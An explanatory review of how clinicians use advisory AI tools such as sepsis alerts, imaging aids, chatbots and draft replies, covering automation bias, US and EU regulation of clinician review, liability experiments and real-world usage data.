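# Designed and actual use of AI decision support by clinicians: automation bias and what usage data reveal

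## What is advisory clinical AI, and how is it meant to be used?

Advisory clinical AI is software that gives clinicians information or a proposal about a patient and leaves the decision to them. Its output can be an alert, a risk score, a suggested diagnosis, an answer to a question or a draft text. Some medical AI works alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a program that screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease and met its accuracy targets without a specialist reading the images.

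*MDEF-AI*, a 2026 framework for evaluating decision support, traces computer advice in medicine from the rule-based expert systems of the 1970s, through software that encoded clinical guidelines, to machine learning models. Clinicians could follow the logic of the older rules, but machine learning models derive their recommendations from statistical patterns that are often hard to interpret. A clinician who wants to check one of these recommendations usually has to go back to the patient and the record.

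Research on how clinicians and AI work together focuses heavily on images and diagnosis. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found 140 empirical studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. Diagnostic interpretation was the subject of 88 studies, treatment decisions of 26, screening and triage of 20, and administrative work and documentation of only 11, with some studies counted in more than one category. They group the working arrangements into three modes: AI as an assistant or second reader, AI that sorts or allocates cases, and AI that proposes something for a human to verify.

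### The forms advice takes

An interruptive alert is a window that opens over the patient's record and prompts the clinician to respond. In December 2022, the University of California San Diego introduced such an alert in two emergency departments to catch sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection in which early treatment matters. A model called COMPOSER estimates each patient's risk, and the alert appears when a nurse opens the chart of a patient whose risk is above a set threshold (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024, *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*).

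Such an alert is based on a risk score, which a hospital can also show by itself. Someone then has to decide how high a score calls for action. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a later version of the San Diego system, in which the model produces a score every hour and a score above 0.75 sends the nurse an alert. Scores between 0.50 and 0.75 had often meant false alarms, so for these the software sends an alert only if a language model ranks severe sepsis among its five most likely diagnoses and also finds a suspicion of bacterial infection.

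Image software marks a finding or suggests a category. For a mammogram, the category may come from BI-RADS, radiologists' standard scale, which runs from 0 (incomplete examination) to 6 (cancer already proven by biopsy). Some of the best evidence that advice can help comes from breast screening. In a Swedish randomized trial of about 106,000 women, Sánchez reports, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and their reading workload fell by 44%.

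A chatbot answers in prose, typically in response to a question the clinician has typed. Good advice in this form has proved harder to turn into good decisions. Sánchez found one randomized trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning. Physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76%, physicians without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%.

Finally, software can draft a clinic note or a message for the clinician to finish. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) studied a system at a large Dutch academic hospital that uses GPT-4 to draft a reply to each patient's message. The clinician sees the message and the draft side by side and chooses whether to start from the draft or a blank page. The software does not let anyone send the draft straight away. Edits can be substantial. For example, *AI-Generated Draft Replies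 Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* prints a 103-word draft about a patient's knee and elbow pain next to the 59-word reply the physician sent.

Accepting, editing and overriding are therefore different physical acts in each case.

| Form | Accepting | Editing | Overriding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptive alert | Clicking the response that calls the doctor or starts treatment | Seldom possible, beyond adding a comment | Clicking a response that rejects the alert, or closing the chart |
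| Risk score | Doing what the hospital's protocol prescribes at that score | Following part of the protocol | Carrying on as before, often with no click at all |
| Image category | Entering the same category in the report | Keeping the marked finding but changing its category | Dismissing the finding |
| Chatbot answer | Writing its diagnosis or plan into the record | Using part of the answer | Closing the window |
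| Draft note or message | Signing or sending the text unchanged | Rewriting some of it first | Deleting it or starting from a blank page |

Some of these acts are recorded much better than others. A click on an alert is logged with a time and a name, but a doctor who reads a chatbot's answer and retypes it may leave no record. Some tools collect more than clicks. TREWS, another sepsis tool, has a page where clinicians enter their own evaluation of the patient. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, clinicians at five hospitals entered an evaluation for 89% of 31,591 alerts, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated.

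### The designed use of a sepsis alert

The designed use of a tool is the sequence of steps that its makers, regulators or the hospital expect the clinician to follow. For the San Diego alert, the sequence is roughly as follows.

1. The nurse examines the patient, measures the vital signs and forms a view of how ill the patient is.
2. Every hour the software takes vital signs, laboratory results, age, sex, other illnesses and current medicines from the record, and calculates the risk of sepsis within the next four hours. If the data look too unlike the cases on which the developers trained the model, it labels the case indeterminate.
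3. The nurse opens the chart of a patient above the threshold. The alert appears, with the main factors that raised the score.
4. The nurse compares those factors with the record and with the patient. A fast pulse may come from infection, but also from pain or bleeding.
5. The nurse chooses one of three responses: no infection suspected, sepsis treatment or workup already in progress, or will notify the doctor immediately. The last comes with a secure chat for reaching the doctor from inside the alert.
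6. The doctor examines the patient, decides about tests, fluids and antibiotics, and documents the decision.

After a response the alert stays silent for that patient, for 8 hours if the nurse suspected no infection and for 12 hours otherwise.

The system relies heavily on the nurse and the doctor to recognize false alerts. Boussina and colleagues set the threshold so that the model would catch 80% of sepsis cases, and earlier work had found that only 20.1% of alerts at that setting were correct, so about four in five alerts concern a patient who does not have sepsis. The team sent the alerts to nurses because they open charts often, while an emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients at once and not have the right chart open. Before launch, the team ran the model in shadow mode, recording its outputs without showing them to the treating staff, while a group of physicians judged whether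 the alerts were accurate and useful.

Nurses left only about 6% of alerts unanswered and chose to notify the doctor in roughly 55%. Of the patients with sepsis, 9.5% died in the hospital, compared with the 11.4% that a statistical model predicted for the same months without the alert. The study compared periods before and after the alert was introduced, without randomization, and deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

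Nothing ensures that the nurse forms a view before seeing the advice. The alert opens with the chart, so a nurse who reads the chart before seeing the patient sees the advice first. Sánchez treats this order as central. In what Sánchez calls calibrated reliance, the clinician forms hypotheses first, treats the output as one item of evidence and looks into any disagreement. At the other extreme, the output anchors the clinician's judgement, and the clinician defers to it when they disagree. Sánchez proposes these as the ends of a continuum and has not observed them as types of clinician. But interviews suggest that both orders occur. *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems*, which brings together qualitative research on such tools, distinguishes clinicians who start from the output when making a decision from those who use it as feedback on a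 decision they have already formed. Most of the studies it covers found people using the same tool in different ways.

### Work as imagined and work as done

Safety researchers distinguish work-as-imagined from work-as-done. In *Can we ever imagine how work is done?*, Hollnagel (2017) defines work-as-imagined as the assumptions people hold, openly or not, about how work should be done, and work-as-done as how someone actually does it. He traces the distinction to a 1955 book on French ergonomics by Ombredane and Faverge, and notes that it came back in the early discussions of resilience engineering, a school of safety research that studies how people keep systems running under changing conditions.

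Designed and actual use differ partly because a plan for the work also assumes the conditions in which it will be done. Planners usually work elsewhere, write in advance, and have incomplete or outdated information about daily practice. For clinical AI, they often overlook conditions in the clinic. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, lists the settings where these tools are actually introduced: a clinic running behind schedule, a short-staffed ward, an inbox full of messages. A procedure that assumes clinicians have a quiet minute to compare an alert with the record may not work in any of them.

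Older schools of management, such as Taylor's scientific management, assumed that the plan was right and that deviating from it was less effective. Hollnagel rejects this and would treat the difference between the plan and the actual work as information about the work. The same applies to AI tools. A nurse who closes a sepsis alert without answering it may have ignored a sick patient, or may have closed it because the doctor was already at the bedside ordering antibiotics. Designed use is the work-as-imagined of an AI tool, and observed use is what researchers find clinicians doing with the tool through logs, trials or direct observation.

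### Automation bias and related errors

The study of how people rely on automated advice grew out of aviation. Airlines and regulators had automated flight systems to reduce human error, and in the 1990s the psychologist Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, began to study the new errors that automation introduced. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, already named medical diagnostics as another field that was adopting automation. By the 2000s researchers were studying such errors in health care too. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) brought together two mostly separate lines of research, on automation bias and on complacency, which is the poor monitoring of an automated system by people with other tasks competing for their attention.

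Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it against other information. It leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice. Suppose a sepsis alert opens for a patient whose breathlessness comes from heart failure, and the doctor doesn't look at the heart scan in the record before ordering the large volume of fluid that the sepsis protocol prescribes. An omission error is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it. At the San Diego threshold, about one sepsis case in five would trigger no alert, and a nurse who has come to rely on the alerts may not think of sepsis in those patients. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) warns against treating the absence of an alert as evidence that the patient does not have the disease.

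Trusting a tool that is usually right is different, and often sensible. Skitka tested 80 students on a simulated flying task in which they kept a marker on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters told the students that the aid was fallible and the gauges were always correct.

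Students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. But they missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while the unaided students missed only 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although a gauge or the map in front of them showed otherwise. They estimated the aid's reliability at about 81%, when it was 94%, so excessive trust in the aid does not explain these errors well. The error rates come from students doing a simple task, so they are little guide to the rates among clinicians.

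These responses were errors because the contrary evidence was in plain view. Clinicians rarely have a gauge that is always correct, so an outsider should call a wrong decision automation bias only after asking what the clinician could have checked at the time. A doctor who follows wrong advice that fits everything else in the record has made a mistake, but checking the record would not have prevented it.

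Anchoring is the pull of a first number or suggestion on a later judgement, even when the person adjusts away from it. For example, a doctor who would have put a patient's risk of sepsis at 20% first sees a score of 70%, doubts it, and settles on 45%. The doctor has checked the advice and partly rejected it, but the final estimate is still 25 percentage points above the unaided one. Researchers measure such shifts using the "weight of advice". Anchoring also happens without computers, and Sánchez lists it among the characteristic errors of unassisted clinical reasoning.

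A default is what happens if the clinician does nothing or takes the easiest step. Whether the default follows the advice depends on the form the advice takes. If a nurse closes the sepsis alert, care continues as before and the advice is not followed. With a drafted clinic note, the default is to accept the advice, because whatever the doctor does not delete enters the record, perhaps including a drug allergy that the patient never mentioned. The Dutch message system weakens this default by making the clinician choose between the draft and a blank page.

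### From author to reviewer

Advisory AI also changes the clinician's role, which AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on health care quality, describes as a shift "from decision-maker to AI reviewer". Instead of producing a diagnosis or letter, the clinician receives one and decides whether to accept, reject or revise it. In all 11 administrative and documentation studies that Strong and colleagues found, a person had to review and sign off the software's suggestions. Hospital coding specialists in one of these studies called the output a "rough draft", for which they remained fully responsible.

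Reviewing can be quicker than writing, but the doctor may examine the evidence less closely. Writing a diagnosis requires assembling the findings first, while a reviewer can approve a plausible one at a glance. AHRQ adds that people remember information better when they have generated it themselves, so a doctor who only reads a drafted note may recall less about the patient later. Greengrass is concerned that clinicians may also stop judging whether the reasoning behind the output is adequate and whether it applies to the patient.

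Many laws and hospital policies nevertheless rely on the clinician's review as a safeguard. These rules are based on assumptions about the review, such as that the clinician has time to do it.

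## What do rules and liability assume about the reviewing clinician?

In the United States, some decision support is not regulated as a medical device because a clinician can check its recommendations. The European Union will require makers of high-risk medical AI to design it so that a person can oversee and overrule it. Both approaches rely heavily on someone checking the output later, in a hospital or clinic that lawmakers do not control.

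### The American test for decision support

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the US, and software that helps diagnose or treat disease can be a device. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision support through the 21st Century Cures Act. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency reads the exemption. The current version dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced one issued on 6 January. The guidance is nonbinding, but the four criteria it interprets are law. Software falls outside device regulation only if its intended purpose meets all of them:

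1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives that person recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the recommendation when deciding about a patient.

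Under the first criterion, image software is a device. This includes a program that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, however well it explains its marks. For software that works from the text and numbers in a patient's record, the fourth criterion often matters most.

To meet it, the FDA recommends that the maker explain in plain language what the software is for, which data it needs, and how the developers built and tested it. The output should also give the clinician relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or unexpected data. In one of the agency's examples, software that lists treatment options for kidney failure passes if it names the practice guidelines behind the list, shows how the patient's data match them, and flags any expected information missing from the record.

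How much explanation is enough remains unsettled. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) discusses software that listened to emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerted dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests without giving reasons. The software missed fewer cardiac arrests than the dispatchers and recognized them faster. In a randomized trial, however, dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more cardiac arrests than dispatchers without them. Hildt thinks the lack of explanations may have contributed, along with the many false alerts, but no study has investigated the reasons. Explanations can also mislead. Some methods produce them with a second, simpler model that approximates the first, so the reasons shown may differ from those that produced the output.

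The FDA treats urgent decisions separately because of automation bias, which it defines much as aviation researchers do. It reasons that automation bias increases in urgent situations because the user lacks time to consider other information. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore cannot meet the fourth criterion. The FDA cites only a 2004 paper from an aeronautics conference to support the claim that urgency increases automation bias.

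The FDA gives paired examples of software it would and would not regulate in practice. It does not intend to enforce device rules against software that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would regulate the same software if it predicted an event within the next 24 hours. Software that recommends a treatment pathway for chronic back pain is also exempt in practice, while software that does so for acute back pain after an injury is not. By this reasoning, the San Diego sepsis alert, which predicts sepsis within four hours, would probably not be exempt.

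The agency used to address urgency mainly under the third criterion. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, the agency removed most of that language in the 6 January version and added new language on urgency to the fourth criterion. The main reason it now gives for regulating these tools is that the clinician lacks time to check.

The FDA normally considers a specific directive to be more than support, so software that gives a single recommendation fails the third criterion. Under the 2026 guidance, however, the agency does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate. One example is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. A clinician who sees one drug instead of five has less to compare and relies more on thinking of the alternatives.

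The test's main weakness is that it concerns intended use. In the FDA's examples of software that passes, the maker expects the clinician to have enough time and training to understand the basis of the advice. The agency notes that some developers may need usability testing to show that their design works. But the four criteria do not require anyone to check whether doctors open the explanation after a hospital installs the software. Choosing a treatment for kidney failure is not an emergency, but a doctor whose clinic is running 40 minutes late may still spend only ten seconds on the list.

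Regulating the software as a device puts its safety and effectiveness under FDA oversight, but it doesn't give the clinicians who receive its alerts more time either.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias and requires makers to enable overseers to remain aware of it, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision. Article 26 requires organizations that use such systems, including hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

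The FDA uses the clinician's check to decide which software it can leave unregulated. Article 14, the European rule, requires that software already under regulation make such a check possible. The European rule is more demanding in that respect, but awareness of automation bias may not prevent it. Skitka's students had been warned about their computer aid and still made automation bias errors.

The Act's high-risk rules, including Article 14, do not yet apply to medical AI. They were originally due to apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed that date. Under the amended *Article 113*, they apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, including medical devices. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that these devices remain high-risk.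 For uses listed in Annex III, such as the triage of emergency patients, the rules apply from 2 December 2027.

Lawmakers said the delay was needed because technical standards and national bodies for assessing products were late. The same regulation allows the European Commission to limit particular AI Act requirements where other product law already protects people equally well, so medical devices may eventually face fewer duties. The regulation also softened a rule on training. Organizations using AI previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but now they must take measures to support its development.

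### A standard for hospitals

The Joint Commission accredits US hospitals, which need accreditation to bill public and private insurers. In September 2025 it issued *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which works with health systems, technology companies and patient advocates. Under the guidance, hospitals should have written AI policies, put named people in charge, train their staff and keep their governing boards informed. They should also monitor AI tools after installation, and check those that inform or drive clinical decisions more often than those that help with paperwork.

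The guidance includes a warning that overreliance on AI could diminish human judgement. However, its list of things to monitor mostly concerns the software: performance, data quality, outcomes, confidence in the outputs, and a process for reporting errors. The list does not include how often clinicians accept or override the advice, so a hospital could follow every item and still not know whether its doctors ever disagree with a tool.

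The guidance was not an accreditation requirement as of April 2026, but *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) suggests that it could plausibly affect liability and may be aspirational for many hospitals. In June 2026 the Joint Commission added a voluntary certification. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that it covers how an organization governs and monitors its AI and does not certify individual products. Assessors may check for written policies on permitted and prohibited uses and examine how well the hospital educates its staff, according to Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026).

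### Why rules rely on the clinician

Clinician review is worthwhile because the software works from the data it receives, while the clinician can talk to the patient, notice that a recorded weight must be wrong, or know that the patient has already refused the recommended operation. The FDA builds this reasoning into its third criterion, under which the professional combines the recommendation with other information and factors that the software may lack.

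Review also makes a trained and licensed person responsible. A patient can ask the doctor why the treatment changed and knows whom to hold to account if the care was negligent. Review can catch errors earlier, too. A nurse at the bedside can question a wrong output before it leads to treatment, while the hospital's monitoring may not show until the next month that the tool has become less accurate.

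This argument depends on how much control the clinician really has. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) quotes Johns Hopkins researchers who argue that responsibility "unduly shifts to the human operator" because people see that person as controlling the technology. The researchers found that people consistently viewed physicians as more liable than AI vendors, regulators, or the health systems that adopted the tools.

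### Six review assumptions

The rules, together with the case for review, take at least six things for granted. No single text lists them all.

1. The clinician sees the output before making the decision. A sepsis alert that opens after the doctor has ordered antibiotics cannot inform that order.
2. The clinician forms an independent judgement. The FDA's fourth criterion has this as its purpose, since clinicians should rely primarily on their own judgement.
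3. The clinician has the time and the information to check. The FDA rejects this assumption for urgent decisions and accepts it for the rest.
4. The clinician rejects wrong outputs and keeps right ones. Article 14 gives the clinician the power to override, but overriding good advice can harm a patient too.
5. Rejecting an output costs the clinician no more than accepting it. The costs include time, effort and legal risk.
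6. The record shows what happened. Article 12 of the AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, and hospitals and courts depend on records when they reconstruct a decision.

A hospital can test several of these assumptions with its own usage data. For the fifth, the best evidence so far on legal costs comes from experiments with mock jurors.

### Does it cost more to reject the advice?

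In November 2026, Bettelheim reported in Axios that doctors who disagree with AI may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. The main study behind the story appeared in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how Michael Bernstein and colleagues presented more than 1,300 members of the public with two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist had missed an abnormality in the chest, which delayed treatment, and the patient died.

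The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of the story, one of which did not mention AI. In the other four, the radiologist had AI assistance, and the versions differed in whether the AI had found the abnormality and whether participants learned its error rates. In the brain case, just over 56% sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI, compared with 50% when the AI had also missed the bleeding and 72.9% when the AI had found it. In the chest case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the cancer.

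The patient's injury and the radiologist's mistake were the same in every version of the brain case. A radiologist who agreed with a wrong AI result lost half the time, while one who disagreed with a correct one lost almost three-quarters of the time. Part of this difference is reasonable, because a correct warning gives the radiologist a reason to look again. But the participants judged the case knowing that the AI had been right, which the radiologist didn't know when deciding.

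When participants learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong, fewer sided with the patient. In the version where the radiologist and the AI both missed the bleeding, the share fell from half to one-third. Bernstein suspects that people tend to think of AI as magic, and said that knowing about its errors made them more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict it.

Whether the radiologist read the scan before seeing the AI result also affected how participants judged the radiologist. In a follow-up published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, the team recruited 282 participants and again used a case in which the radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), the patient received t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug, which made the bleeding worse. In one version, the radiologist read the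 scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the AI result and again afterwards. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after one reading, compared with 53% after two.

The second version comes much closer to the independent judgement in the second assumption, and participants were less likely to find against the radiologist in that version, though slightly more than half still did. It also takes more time because it requires an additional reading.

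### Liability for following wrong advice

The radiology studies concern missed findings. Treatment advice raises the question of a doctor's liability for harming a patient by following a wrong recommendation. Legal scholars had worried that doctors would avoid AI advice that departs from standard care, because the law tends to protect doctors who provide standard care.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment conducted in March 2020 with about 2,000 US adults. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor received a chemotherapy dosage recommendation from an AI system. The system recommended either the standard dose, 900 mg every three weeks, or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor either followed the recommendation or gave the other dose. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants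 then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults and extended it to 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians matter because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, whereas American courts use lay juries. The table groups the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

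| Participants | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 (Tobia and colleagues) | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 (Tacconelli and colleagues) | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

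In every group, doctors received higher ratings when the AI had recommended the dose they gave. Among US adults in 2020, ratings were 1.22 points higher when the AI agreed, whichever dose the doctor gave. By 2023 this difference had shrunk to 0.42 points. In Germany, the differences in physicians' ratings of the standard dose and other adults' ratings of the nonstandard dose were small enough to be due to chance.

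In the "AI agreed" columns, the doctor had followed advice that turned out to be wrong for the patient, and in the other columns the doctor had rejected advice that was right. Participants were generally more forgiving of doctors who had followed the advice than of those who had rejected it, as in the brain scan study.

Tacconelli and colleagues mainly compare accepting with rejecting the same recommendation. When the AI recommended standard care, accepting it was rated clearly more reasonable than rejecting it in all four groups. When the AI recommended nonstandard care, the two choices received similar ratings, so a doctor has more freedom to accept or reject unusual advice. The researchers conclude that doctors who want to minimize liability have a strong incentive to follow AI advice that matches standard care.

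These experiments suggest that the fifth assumption is false for legal costs, at least in the eyes of potential jurors. The size of the extra legal cost in real courts is much less certain. The participants read short invented cases and heard no opposing experts. Most malpractice claims settle, and few precedents involve AI. The ratings in the dosage studies were also fairly lenient overall, with even the lowest, 3.87, close to the middle of the scale. Every case also started from an injury, whereas a doctor who is confident that the advice is wrong can reduce the risk of a lawsuit by preventing the injury.

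Fear of liability can still change decisions. Suppose a doctor believes that an AI warning has a probability *p* of being right, and expects a personal loss of *R* for wrongly rejecting it or *A* for wrongly accepting it. A doctor who considers only these losses will reject the warning when *p* × *R* is smaller than (1 − *p*) × *A*, or equivalently when *p* is below *A* / (*A* + *R*). If the two losses are equal, the doctor rejects warnings that are less than 50% likely to be right. If the loss for wrongly rejecting is four times as large, the threshold falls to 20%, so the doctor also accepts warnings that are between 20% and 50% likely to be right, even though they are probably false.

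A low threshold may be right for the patient, since missing a brain bleed is usually far worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. But liability could push it lower than the patient's interests justify. Grayson Baird, a co-author of the radiology studies, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive to agree with the AI because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". Patients then go through the anxiety and discomfort of extra tests, which everyone pays for.

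In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients, Bettelheim reports. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations. Depending on its wording, such a shield could worsen the imbalance. It would protect a doctor who followed wrong advice but might not cover one who rejected correct advice, because the AI product would not have caused that harm.

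### When only an override needs a reason

Hospitals can create a similar imbalance through software design. An alert may let the clinician accept with one click but require a written or selected reason for an override. Requiring a reason is sensible because it helps the hospital learn why staff reject the tool's advice and may prevent careless dismissals. But it also makes agreeing the easier choice, especially on a busy shift.

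The written reason can also become evidence. If a doctor dismisses a sepsis alert by typing "heart failure, no infection" and the patient does have sepsis, a lawyer can quote that reason in court. A colleague who accepts a false alert and gives too much fluid to a patient with heart failure has written no comparable explanation. But a good reason may protect the doctor by showing that someone examined the patient and considered the advice, much as the second reading protected some radiologists. None of the four experiments varied whether the doctor had to write a reason, so the net effect on liability is unknown.

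Accepting a tool's advice can also take more effort than rejecting it. The San Diego nurses could reject an alert with one click, while accepting it meant contacting a doctor and starting more work. A hospital therefore has to compare the effort of accepting and rejecting for each tool, including the work that follows the click.

Asking for reasons only after overrides also weakens the sixth assumption, because the hospital collects no explanations from clinicians who agreed. In the log, a clinician who accepted the recommendation after five minutes with the patient's chart can look the same as one who never opened it.

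## How does actual use differ from the design?

Clinicians depart from the designed use of AI tools in at least five ways. They don't use the tool, open it only after they have decided, use it for a purpose its makers didn't plan, hear its output from a colleague, or accept its output without the check the design relies on. Some of these departures are sensible. For example, a doctor who already knows the answer may lose nothing by not consulting a chatbot.

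| Departure | What happens in practice | What the tool's log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Not opened | The clinician decides without seeing the output | An unanswered output, or nothing at all if the tool is optional |
| Opened after the decision | The clinician has a plan and looks for confirmation | An ordinary use, unless the log also gives the time of the decision |
| Used for another purpose | A tool built to find facts receives a question about the diagnosis | The text of the question, if the hospital stores it |
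| Relayed by someone else | A nurse reads the output and passes it to the doctor | The nurse's click, without the doctor's reasons |
| Accepted without the planned check | The clinician copies or acts on the output after a glance | An acceptance that looks the same as a careful one |

### Leaving the tool closed

SHAKED is a decision support system that combines several large language models. In a 2026 *Nature Medicine* study, doctors in the emergency department of a large referral hospital used it for four weeks. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the study covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units, one using SHAKED and one working as usual. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers detected no adverse events.

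Even so, adoption of SHAKED fell from 68% to 30% over the study period. Each additional hour on shift lowered the odds that a doctor would open the tool by 28% (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%). At that rate, a doctor who opens it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 29% after four hours and about 10% after eight.

Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue and argues that clinicians drop non-essential software to protect their speed when the department fills up. The hourly figure fits that explanation, but it could also reflect doctors seeing fewer new patients late in a shift and mostly finishing work on people whose diagnosis is already clear. Hours on shift also reset every day, so they cannot by themselves explain why adoption fell over four weeks. Some doctors may have lost interest in a new tool, or learned which cases it helped with.

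There is some evidence that doctors used the tool selectively. The odds of use were about three times as high for radiology consultations, although the confidence interval is wide (1.58 to 5.63 times). Yesil concludes that doctors kept the tool for complex decisions where it was worth the effort.

The falling use also limits what the study's comparison of the two units can show. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations took 9.4 minutes less in the unit with SHAKED, a difference that could be due to chance. Because doctors in that unit often left the tool closed, the comparison measures the effect of making SHAKED available and is only weak evidence of its effect when doctors used it. Low use does not weaken the finding of 99 appropriate outputs, because reviewers can judge an output that no doctor has read.

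Doctors neglected older tools for more specific reasons. *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems* reviews 21 qualitative studies, eight of which examined tools in real use. An emergency physician in one of them said of a sepsis score that "most of us ignore it" because it did not help with what to do next. Clinicians in China, interviewed for a 2021 study of software that recommended diagnoses, lacked the time to use its features and found that entering the data it needed did not fit into seeing patients. Some of these problems could be fixed. The review also describes an Austrian hospital's tool for predicting delirium, which first showed risk as a percentage. Shortly after the launch, the team replaced this with three visual risk categories, which clinicians found easier to act on.

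Chat tools built into the patient record are popular, but many clinicians with access do not use them. Scout, at Duke University's hospitals, searches a patient's record and answers questions about it, with a citation for every claim. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 80,465 tasks from 2,635 users. Of 833 people with early access, 126 (15.1%) never opened Scout. Among users with long enough follow-up, 45.9% used it in the sixth month after their first month.

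Stanford offered a similar tool, ChatEHR, to about 7,000 physicians and advanced practice providers in September 2025. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the first three months, 1,075 people completed the training and about 100 used the tool on a given day. In Brussels, 28 senior physicians tried a chat assistant for a month. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) reports that 18 used it daily and five stopped using it after first exploring it.

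A clinician who ignores Scout or ChatEHR reads the record without help, as before. Ignoring a tool matters more when the hospital relies on it to catch what clinicians miss, as it does with a sepsis alert.

### Opening it after the decision

Logs rarely record when a clinician reached a decision, so the best evidence on timing comes from watching people work. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, asked 12 US clinicians to think aloud while working through two difficult cases, based on real patient records, with access to a language model. One participant described a complete antibiotic plan before asking the model how to adjust the vancomycin dose for poor kidney function. The answer ran to several paragraphs and included alternative treatments, but the participant stopped reading at the dose.

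Clinicians used the model to look up facts in 86% of the encounters, and in 70% they scanned the answer for a number, a drug name or a sign that they were right. One was looking only for "the part that tells me if what I'm doing is okay". Several knew the model could do more but deliberately kept their questions narrow, to stay in control or to avoid long answers.

For *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots*, Siden, Kerman and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 physicians who had worked on mock cases with GPT-4, then analyzed chat logs for 253 cases from two randomized trials. Physicians most often either pasted in the whole case or typed short queries, as they would in a search engine. Those who typed short queries often already knew how they would answer and needed only a detail or two. On each of the five treatment cases, between two and five physicians did not use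 the chatbot at all.

Deciding before consulting the AI gives the clinician the independent judgement that regulators want. But it protects the patient only if the advice can still change the plan. A doctor who asks how two antibiotics compare will probably not learn that the patient has no infection. Even when the answer contains an objection, the doctor may stop reading before reaching it.

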